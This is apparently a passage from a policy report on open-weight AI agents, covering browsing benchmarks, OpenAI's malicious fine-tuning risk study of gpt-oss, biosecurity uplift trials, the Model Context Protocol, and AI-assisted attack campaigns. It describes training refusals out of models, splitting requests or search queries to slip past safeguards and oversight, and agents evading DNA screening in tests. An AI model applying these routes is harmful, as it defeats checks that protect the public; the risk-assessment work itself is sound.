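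The usual measure of progress is BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but very hard to find. A question might describe a person only through scattered details of a career. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists November 2025 scores of 51.5% for OpenAI's deep research and, among open-weight models, 45.1% for GLM-4.6, 43.4% for Tongyi DeepResearch and 40.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. That same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that scored 60.2%, passing the original deep research nine months after its release. TestingCatalog reported that Kimi K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without losing track of its task.

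The lag then shrank further. The table gives scores that Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for agents, compiled up to October 2026. The models' own developers reported most of these scores.

| System | Weights | BrowseComp (%) | Reported in 2026 | Known settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Closed | 92.2 | July | Four agents in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 91.5 | September | One agent, best result at any effort level |
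| Kimi K3 | Open | 91.2 | July | Maximum effort, context shortened at 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 90.8 | July | Search, page fetching and code, 10-million-token budget |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 90.4 | July | Single model |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 86.3 | April | Several agents in Moonshot's hosted system |
| AREX-2 | Open | 84.0 | September | Up to 1,500 turns |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 83.4 | April | Maximum effort, one attempt |
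| GLM-5.1 | Open | 79.3 | April | Context management |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same scores for Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published Sol's 90.4% on 9 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3's 91.2% a week later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that outsiders could not yet run the model themselves, because Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July. On that schedule, the weights would come out 18 days after OpenAI published the score for single-agent Sol.

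BrowseComp now overstates how close open systems are to hosted ones, because the top scores are bunched near the maximum and the developers chose their own budgets. The scores also count answers that the models remember rather than find by searching. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with no search tool, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of 80 questions adapted from BrowseComp. The model may have relied on broad knowledge, or it may have seen the questions in training, because they have been public since 2025.

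Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, so most people would have to rent it from a company with a large cluster. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* puts the cost of the model's best BrowseComp run at $2.03 per question. AREX-2 needs much less hardware. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence made it by training Qwen3.8-27B, a general open-weight model, for research tasks, and published its scaffold too. AREX-2 has 27 billion weights, few enough for one large graphics processor, yet it scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. The 1,500-turn allowance lets the small model make up for its size with a long search, which uses some of the computation that its size saves.

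The software around a model still affects these scores. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% when its scaffold periodically discarded the old history and 69.0% with a simpler way of condensing it. Using several agents also raised scores, from 74.9% to 78.4% for Kimi K2.5 in Moonshot's "swarm" and from 88.0% to 93.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot released the weights of its K2 models, but Steel.dev classes the swarm software as closed, so someone with those weights would have to write an equivalent and pay for the additional agents.

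### Separating the search engine from the model

Live-web scores cannot separate a model's skill from the quality of its search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so researchers could change the retriever and keep everything else the same. People verified that the collection contained the evidence for each of 830 BrowseComp questions. It also included documents that looked relevant but were not. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

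| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Gain (points) | Searches per question, with the better retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 (closed) | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort (open) | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 8.7 |
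| Qwen3-32B (open) | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b were each tested with BM25 and with a dense retriever, so the effect of the model can be separated from that of the retriever. GPT-5 with the dense retriever leads gpt-oss-120b with BM25 by 41.5 points. The retriever accounts for 14.2 of those points, about a third, and the model for 27.2, with no interaction between the two. The retriever's share was the easy part to close, since the dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is free to download.

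The other two thirds came mostly from how the models searched. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the relevant documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. The gap was 10 points, compared with 25 when they had to search for the documents themselves. Qwen3-32B could read the evidence well enough, but it usually searched once or not at all, despite instructions to use the search tool. Raising gpt-oss-20b's effort setting from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%.

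These models date from 2025, before open developers had put much agent training into their weights. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, later tested several of them on the live web with the same rented search engines and the same limits. In the results reported in OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026), the models could search for up to 25 turns and read only the extracts in the search results. They could not fetch pages or run code.

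| Model | Exa (%) | Parallel (%) | Perplexity (%) | Cost per question with Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 89.0 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.8 | 77.9 | 82.4 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.4 | 69.1 | 77.0 | $0.08 |

Switching between search companies changed a model's score by 5 to 10 points. Switching from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to Opus 5 raised it by 12 to 17, so the closed model kept a clear advantage when both used the same search engine. But V4 Flash belongs to DeepSeek's small, cheap line, and a comparison with Kimi K3 might give a different result. The number of questions also varied, and DeepSeek's score with Perplexity is based on 100, giving it a margin of error of about eight points either way.

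The limit on search turns had the largest effect. Using Perplexity, Opus 5 scored 35.8% with one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. Anyone willing to pay for the tokens can raise that limit.

OpenRouter's results also give some indication of how much the rest of a hosted product adds. Anthropic reported 90.8% for Opus 5 with page fetching, code execution and a budget of ten million tokens. In OpenRouter's bare loop, the same model came within two points of that score. GPT-5.6 Sol fell about eight points short of OpenAI's reported score. OpenRouter ran both models at a lower effort level than the developers used for their best runs, and it graded the answers differently. Sol did no better with OpenAI's own search service, scoring 77.8%, the same as with Exa and below its 82.4% with Perplexity, though the OpenAI figure is based on only 99 questions.

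### Depending on someone else's index

An open agent with a rented search engine can thus come close to a hosted product on BrowseComp, but it still depends on a company that owns an index of the live web. Even BrowseComp-Plus, which was meant to remove that dependence, was built with commercial search. Chen and colleagues found the supporting pages with OpenAI's o3 and its web search, and collected the misleading ones through SerpAPI, a company that sells Google's search results in machine-readable form. They dropped 137 of 1,142 questions because they could not download every page that o3 had cited. Some of the addresses did not exist, and the scraping software could not retrieve others.

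Suppliers of search access have become less dependable for people who rent an index. Microsoft closed its Bing search interface to most outside developers in August 2025 and directed them to a tool in its Azure agent platform. Google sued SerpApi that December for scraping its search results. Another change affects anyone who wants to build an index. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

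Open agents can still search the web, but they now depend on a different company to do it. OpenRouter compared three independent search companies in 2026, and an agent's owner can switch between them by changing a setting. However, fewer large indexes are open to everyone, and a newcomer now has more trouble crawling the web than the established search engines had.

People can avoid the rented service by keeping their own index. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues built a BM25 index from ClimbMix, NVIDIA's public collection of 553 million documents for training language models. It takes up 559 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. With this index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% on the 80 questions adapted from BrowseComp, while two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 27.5% and 16.3%.

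Here too, how the models searched mattered more than the number of searches. Gemma and Sol made a similar number of tool calls per question, 23.5 and 21.5, but Sol's found evidence for 75.5% of the reasoning steps and Gemma's for 31.4%. Sol gave 34 wrong answers across the study's four question sets and corrected 32 of them when the researchers supplied the right documents. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did not test a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so their results don't separate the effect of closed training from the effect of size.

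The researchers selected questions that their collection could answer, so the 85% score on a home-made index doesn't show that it is nearly as good as the live web. They kept 80 of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus and dropped the rest because ClimbMix lacked a decisive fact or the question failed a later check. A fixed collection also contains nothing published after it was assembled. That may not matter much for common knowledge, but it matters a great deal for obscure or recent pages, which are when an agent most needs to search.

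Larger private collections also bring technical problems. When Chen and colleagues expanded their collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the dense retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents work without an index and search the files directly with ordinary terminal commands. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that this approach runs into difficulty as the collection grows. Lin and colleagues, who want every part of agentic search to be open, expect the first systems to be hybrids in which a closed model may still direct the work.

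A rented search index restores some of the oversight of misuse that open weights remove, because the search company receives every query and can refuse it. An agent that breaks one question into twenty searches reveals more about its user's purpose than a single search would, because the queries show the steps of the plan in order. This oversight is still weaker than a model provider's, because the search company does not receive the original request, the model's reasoning or the finished answer. Many of the queries will also look ordinary on their own, and a careful user can divide them among several companies. A private index avoids this oversight entirely, but its material is older and less extensive. How much that would hamper someone with a dangerous aim depends on how much browsing helps with the task, which OpenAI measured for biology and cybersecurity before it released gpt-oss.

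## What web browsing added in OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of its two models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, let it browse the web, and compared it with other open and closed models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they call this method malicious fine-tuning. It imitates what someone might do after downloading the weights. Refusal rates, which developers often use to judge the danger of an open-weight model, are a poor guide to the risk from such a person, who can train the refusals away.

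### The adversary OpenAI imitated

The imagined adversary is a skilled team with a seven-figure US dollar computing budget and good reinforcement learning software. It can collect specialist training data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues played the role of this adversary using OpenAI's own training software, which is probably better than anything most outsiders have.

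OpenAI removed refusals by rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. This step probably needs far less than the full budget, since people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

The biology training combined public and internal question sets with exercises in finding deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also included the browsing data OpenAI had used to train deep research, because the researchers wanted to improve gpt-oss's existing ability to browse. An outside team would have to make its own browsing data, as Alibaba did for Tongyi DeepResearch.

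The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of them maliciously fine-tuned, and the closed model was o3. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what a persistent user might get by tricking the safeguards or splitting a request into harmless pieces.

### Gains in biology

Four of the biology tests were OpenAI's own and covered practical laboratory know-how, mistakes in written procedures, troubleshooting, and long-answer questions about the stages of a biological attack. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more with OpenAI, mostly on laboratory work with viruses and other pathogens. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves and served as proxies for knowledge an attacker would need.

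Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated for experts. Much of an increase like that comes from ability that the weights already had but refusals had hidden.

Removing refusals and adding OpenAI's public browsing harness may not require millions of dollars. A team with a smaller budget could probably get a good part of the same improvement, but not any part that came from OpenAI's private browsing data and long training run.

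Even with this help, gpt-oss did not outperform o3 overall. On OpenAI's tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the rest, and it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The researchers used a hosted product, Perplexity Deep Research, to stand in for R1 with browsing. They wanted to know how much an open model gains from a search tool, but they lacked the capacity to train every rival as they had trained gpt-oss. They chose Perplexity's product because a press report and posts by the company's chief executive implied that it ran R1 with a browsing scaffold, extra training, or both.

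This was a reasonable but loose stand-in. Outsiders could not check how much Perplexity had changed the weights, or how much the product's answers depended on its search index. The gap of 3 to 5 points is therefore between two whole systems, each with its own weights, browsing training and search engine.

Using more computing at test time did not improve the model's score on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how. The researchers had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. The same technique had added about five points to deep research's score on GAIA.

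Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 70% of attempts and another in 30%, and its wrong answers to each question are always the same. A single attempt at each scores 50% on average. With enough votes, the model always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so the average is still 50%. A model that lacks a piece of specialist knowledge may well err consistently, and a search can then supply the missing fact when more votes from the same weights cannot.

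As a safeguard, OpenAI had filtered the data before training gpt-oss, removing some hazardous biology text and roughly halving the weight of several biology datasets. To see whether this had lowered the model's ability, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on about twice as much biology data. After the same anti-refusal training, o4-mini did no better on biology. They concluded that the filtering had brought no easy gains in safety, but said that restoring the removed documents might still make the model more capable. With a browser, the model could still find the removed facts if they were on the open web.

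### Why the browser barely helped in cybersecurity

The main cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of them, giving it a terminal, common security tools and a browser, and kept a professional-level set for the final test. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

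The training raised the professional score by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

Removing refusals and adding browsing had both helped in biology but did almost nothing in cybersecurity. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and it seldom used the browser. According to a model that classified the records, gpt-oss did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful 4% of the time. If both figures refer to all attempts, browsing was useful in roughly 15% of the attempts that included it.

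Browsing most likely helped with questions about obscure laboratory problems because the answer, or most of it, is often on a web page that the model can find and read. It most likely helped less with hacking puzzles because the decisive facts are in the target, where the model discovers them by running commands and reading the output. A general article about the type of weakness adds little to what the model already knows.

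The failures Wallace and colleagues observed fit this explanation. gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, used hints poorly and dropped promising approaches too early. These are weaknesses in how the model was trained to work as an agent, and finding information on the web does not fix them.

The design of the test also made browsing less useful. Many of these puzzles have published solutions, so the researchers kept the model from copying them by blocking every site they could identify that hosted solutions or source code, along with most pages that named the challenge. But an intruder facing a documented flaw in common software can read anything published about it. The 4% figure is a fair measure of how much browsing helps with an unfamiliar puzzle, but it probably understates the help with known weaknesses. Blocking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because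 OpenAI also blocked some sources in one of the biology tests.

Whether browsing helps may depend on whether a model is answering questions or carrying out a task, rather than on the field. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, includes a biology test that resembles the hacking puzzles. Agents tried to get DNA sequences past screening tools installed in the test environment, which may differ from the ones commercial suppliers use. They had a terminal, local databases and web search. Most of the 13 open-weight models relied mainly on the local tools, and only some looked up methods online. Reflection found that the scores depended on the design each agent submitted. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%.

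Repeated attempts have a different value in hacking than in multiple-choice biology, because capturing a flag shows that the attempt worked. One success among many failures is enough, with no need to choose an answer by voting across attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would risk detection. Later cyber tests with much larger token budgets have produced considerably different results.

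### Unequal treatment of the open models

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available in open weights but would not advance it much. Their comparison favoured gpt-oss, which was maliciously fine-tuned and had a browser, while most of the rival models had neither advantage. They acknowledge that this led them to underestimate the rivals' worst-case abilities.

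This bias strengthens the conclusion behind the decision to release gpt-oss. If DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model comes close to gpt-oss without special training, it would probably come closer with it, and gpt-oss would add even less to what is already available. However, the study underestimates what open weights plus search can do, because the only open rival with a browser was the model inside Perplexity's product, which nobody had trained for dangerous biology.

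The scaffolds were also simple, with little more than a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better when the scaffold tracked their progress and divided tasks among several of them. For cybersecurity, they tried a few additions, such as having the model propose several next steps and pick the best, but none raised scores by more than four points. Their training dataset was also small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

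More basically, an exam on laboratory troubleshooting measures knowledge that an attacker would need, but doesn't show that someone could use it. The choice of test can also affect how the models rank. On OpenAI's new troubleshooting test, gpt-oss beat all the open models it was compared with, even before malicious fine-tuning, while on the long-answer test the fine-tuned version matched them.

Newer open-weight models do well on tests of this kind without a browser. Reflection gave 13 of them the current versions of SecureBio's tests, one question at a time and without tools.

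| SecureBio test | Expert reference (%) | Kimi K3 (%) | Beam (%) | Best open-weight model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| World-class biology | 14.0 | 47.9 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text only | 21.1 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |

These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 results, because SecureBio has since revised some of the question sets. They do suggest that a model can now answer many questions of this type without search. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague, according to the description of the procedure for such tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

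### The "High" rating of ChatGPT agent

The closed model in OpenAI's comparison, o3, was no longer the company's most capable product. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, 19 days before the gpt-oss study appeared. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a model from the same family as o3, with deep research's ability to investigate a subject, a visual browser, a terminal and access to users' other accounts. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI classified as "High" for biological risk, a label for systems that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

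There is little evidence that the tools made the difference. ChatGPT agent scored much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification a precaution. Deep research could already browse and run code, and OpenAI had rated it only "Medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk that February.

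The later classifications apply to models, regardless of which product they run in. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, citing ChatGPT agent as the precedent. In August 2026, OpenAI gave the same classification to new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced the everyday model in ChatGPT. It also treated both as High in cybersecurity. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues had found that every model fell well short of that level.

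OpenAI still considers tools when it designs safeguards, and it added protections to ChatGPT agent because of its terminal and wider reach. But when OpenAI explained why GPT-5.5 Pro did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some biological tests, it cited computing and training. GPT-5.5 Pro could use roughly ten times as much computing for each answer, and OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or the creation of biological threats.

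If the ability that earns a High rating lies mostly in the weights, open-weight models will acquire it as they improve. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that this open-weight model matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5.2 is newer than gpt-5-thinking, so by June 2026 open-weight models had probably passed the general ability of the first models that OpenAI rated High. This comparison doesn't cover biological ability, because CAISI tested only GLM-5.2's willingness to answer biology questions. The model answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

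### People with AI and people with only the web

A trial with human participants can measure what an exam leaves out. Some people get an AI system, others get only the ordinary web, and the difference in how well they do the same task is called uplift. Most trials in 2025 were small. In one by Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group, performance was 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the web alone, and 1.70 times as high with Sonnet 4. The results of a ten-person laboratory pilot tended to favour the AI group, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

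Larger trials followed in 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, while Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve on a computer. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with some basic science knowledge to write attack plans, which experts graded. Reflection's trial, also done on paper, compared its own model with Kimi K3.

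| Trial | People | Result with AI | Result with web only | Open-weight arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 5.2% finished the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Just over 17% accuracy | About 5% | No separate arm |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 of 527 | No material uplift | Baseline for the comparison | None |
| Reflection | 20 | Mean score 6.6 with Kimi K3, 0.4 with Beam | No such group | Both arms |

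Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. AI helps more with written answers than with laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants needed a protocol but also had to choose materials, handle cells and recover from mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing uplift figures directly across such different settings.

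So few people finished the laboratory work that the trial could have missed a moderate effect of AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them considerably.

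Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the gain, since accuracy rose about three and a half times. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Participants could use several closed models and request a report from Google's Deep Research once an hour. Nearly 90% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so refusals did little to hinder them.

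In that trial, the AI group's advantage disappeared on a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 0.534, against 0.582 for the group with only the web. The researchers suspect that providing the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. If so, part of what AI gives a novice is help in finding the right source, which browsing also gave gpt-oss. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some of the models refused.

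Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new plans and revisions of old ones, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring range. The model did not meet this standard in biology, though a smaller benefit could have gone unreported. Among the experts who graded the AI-assisted biology plans, the scientific experts put the chance of delivering a weapon at 7% on average, while the experts on terrorism and organised crime put it at 25%.

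The trials barely examined open-weight models. Hong and colleagues supplied only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues offered "a range of other models" besides the closed ones they name, but did not test any open-weight model separately. Gupta and colleagues tested one unreleased model.

Reflection tested open weights, but without a web-only group. Participants could use only their assigned model, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores make this plausible, but uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it, and the trial did not measure how they do without it.

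A trial to measure what novices lose when a hosted product refuses to help them would need at least three groups with the same task and the same web access. One group would use the hosted product without refusals, another would use an open-weight model in a good public scaffold, and the third would use no AI. The difference between the first two groups' results would measure the loss, and comparing each with the third group would show how much each system adds to web access alone.

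## The Model Context Protocol and interchangeable agent tools

A good public scaffold needs tools, and many useful ones belong to other people. A mailbox, a company database and a security scanner each have their own commands and ways of logging in, so an agent needs a connector, which is software that translates between the agent and the tool. Before late 2024, developers usually wrote each connector for a single AI application. OpenAI could pay for many connectors, while people running downloaded weights had to find or write their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets one connector work with every application that follows the standard.

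### From M×N connectors to M+N

If M applications each need to use N tools, developers may have to write as many as M × N connectors. Hugging Face's *Introduction to Model Context Protocol* calls this the M×N problem. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one piece of software to support it, or about M + N in total. For 10 applications and 100 tools, the number falls from 1,000 to 110.

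The figure of 1,000 is a maximum, since nobody connects every tool to every application. Developers would have built connectors for popular products anyway, so the standard helps small applications most. A free scaffold with a few hundred users can adopt the protocol once and then use many of the same tools as ChatGPT.

### One exchange, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude's desktop app or a free scaffold. It manages permissions, passes information to the model and keeps the full conversation. A server is a program that offers tools or data, on the user's computer or over the internet. A client is a component of the host that communicates with exactly one server.

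Suppose a town library runs an MCP server for its catalogue, and a reader asks an AI application whether *Middlemarch* is on the shelf.

1. The reader adds the library's server in the application's settings, and the host creates a client for it. The client can send a `server/discover` message to find out which features the server supports.
2. The client sends `tools/list`. The server returns the name of one tool, `find_book`, with a description ("Search the catalogue by title") and a note that it requires a title.
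3. The host puts the tool's description into the prompt along with the reader's question, and the model processes both as text.
4. The model outputs a tool call, which in simplified form is `find_book(title: "Middlemarch")`. The host checks that the reader allows this, and the client sends the call to the server in a `tools/call` message.
5. The server searches the catalogue and returns "Two copies, one on the shelf at Central branch". The host adds this to the prompt and runs the model again, and the model writes an answer for the reader.

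Earlier versions of the protocol required an opening handshake before any of this. The current version, announced in July on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), makes every request self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to track something between calls, such as a list of reserved books, can return an identifier for the model to include in later calls. The maintainers found that this works better than hiding the information in the connection, though the model has to keep track of the identifier.

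The protocol does not involve the model's weights. The host converts the tool descriptions into whatever format its model learned in training, and converts the model's output back into a standard message. Replacing the model therefore requires no change to the server. The sample call in the July announcement includes the application's name and version but nothing that identifies the model. Unless the application reveals which model it uses, the library cannot determine whether a request came from a closed model or from open weights running on someone's own computer.

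### From Anthropic's project to a shared standard

According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the first release consisted of the specification, software development kits, and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Anthropic's rivals adopted the protocol within months. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 26 March 2025 that OpenAI would support the protocol across its products. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed support in Gemini that April.

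In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders. The same maintainers stayed in charge of technical decisions. The transfer reassured competitors that Anthropic would not control the standard, but it made little difference to who could use it. The protocol had been open source from the start, so even people Anthropic refused to serve could use it.

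Model Context Protocol (2025), which announced the transfer, reported more than 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which its publisher updates monthly from the official download services and server registry, reported about 656 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. The registry then listed 64,935 servers, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier.

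Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the protocol, because automated systems download the same software again whenever they rebuild a program. Monthly downloads of the Python kit fell from about 330 million in August 2026 to 230 million in September, then rose to 292 million in October. Automated systems are a more likely cause of such large changes than people giving up the protocol and returning a month later. The registry also doesn't show how many of its servers work well or have any users. For comparison, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported just over 950 servers in Claude's own directory.

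### Frameworks, skill files and gateways

People can choose among free scaffolds much as they choose tools. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. OpenHands keeps a record of every event and can pass work to other agents. OpenCode is a coding agent for the terminal. Goose, which Block developed and gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, runs on the user's computer and gets its tools through MCP. All four work with models from several developers.

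These frameworks vary in their features but have much in common. Rombaut read the source code of 13 coding agents and found that 11 combined several of the same five basic loops, such as planning before acting, or testing a program and repairing it. Rombaut could not include Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source code, which has since leaked.

The investment banking benchmark by Lau and colleagues combines these parts for harmless work. The agents used MCP to reach three sources of company information, including a market data service and a database of US regulatory filings. The researchers ran the benchmark in Harbor, a public framework that keeps the tasks, scaffold and model separate, so anyone can replace one without rebuilding the others. The agents made up to 539 model calls per task, and 97% of their steps involved calling a tool or writing and running code.

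A skill file contains instructions for a particular job, such as how a company formats its reports or which checks to make before submitting code. It is usually a text file, sometimes with scripts alongside it. The scaffold shows the model a short description and loads the full instructions when a task needs them. Hugging Face distinguishes skills, which teach a model how to do something, from MCP, which gives it the means to do it. A skill for the library example might explain how to search for a book whose title the reader has half forgotten.

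Because skills are ordinary text, they work with any model that can follow them. People can publish and download them as easily as scaffolds. A related format, OpenAI's AGENTS.md, holds instructions for coding agents. More than 60,000 software projects had adopted it by the end of 2025. Skills may be less widespread. Rombaut cites a survey of 2,926 code repositories that found developers rarely used them.

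Gateways let users swap models even in a scaffold built for one company's models. Claude Code, for example, sends requests in Anthropic's format. A gateway can translate each request into the format another model's server uses, then translate the answer back so that the scaffold can process it like an answer from Claude. Researchers can use this method to compare several models without changing the scaffold.

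The substitute model may handle the scaffold's prompts badly because the developer wrote them for a different model, which could explain why Kimi K2 Thinking lost points in Anthropic's Agent SDK. A gateway run by a third party can also make oversight harder, because the model's provider sees the third party's account and may not know who sent the request.

### What people still have to supply

MCP specifies how an application should log in to a service, but users still need an account. Someone can download a server for a company's database but can't get any data from it without a password. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Services can also charge for access, so the code that connects an agent to a market data company may be free while the data costs thousands of dollars a year.

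Tools also increase the amount of computing needed, because their descriptions take up space in the prompt. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions that Zapier, a company that links online services, offers 30,000 tools. If each description took up 100 tokens, the full set would take up three million tokens, more than most models can read at once.

Microsoft expects large tool catalogues to cause new kinds of failure. Anthropic's hosted service now has a feature that searches thousands of tools for relevant ones, and developers of public scaffolds can write a similar search. The model must still choose the right tool from the shortlist, supply sensible inputs and detect wrong results. It learns these habits in training, and the protocol doesn't affect them.

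### Standard tools in documented attacks

Three investigations describe attackers who combined commercial AI services with ordinary security software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers an operation run through Claude Code. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes break-ins that Amazon's security researchers found at organisations using FortiGate, a common brand of firewall. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attacker who ran a DeepSeek model in an open-source agent.

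| Campaign | Model and access | What the model did | What other software did |
|---|---|---|---|
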